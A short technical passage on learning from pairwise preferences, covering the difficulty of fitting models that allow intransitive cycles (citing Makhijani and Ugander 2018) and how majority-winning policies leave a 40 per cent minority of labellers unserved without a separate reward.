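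Learning a model that allows cycles is harder than fitting one score per item. With the Bradley–Terry model and one free score per item, any locally best fit is the best overall. In *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, Makhijani and Ugander (2018) prove that parametric models of the kind they study lose this property if they allow cycles. They propose a model in which each item has three scores and the item ahead on most of them wins. This model can reproduce any set of pairwise probabilities for three items, but training may stop at a poor solution.

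Methods that do without a single score don't protect a minority either. If 60 per cent of labellers prefer the fast walk and 40 per cent the steady one, the fast walk has a preference margin of 0.1, and the policy that no other can beat is to walk fast every time. The other 40 per cent would get what they asked for only if they had a separate reward, with either a separate policy or one that takes the user into account.
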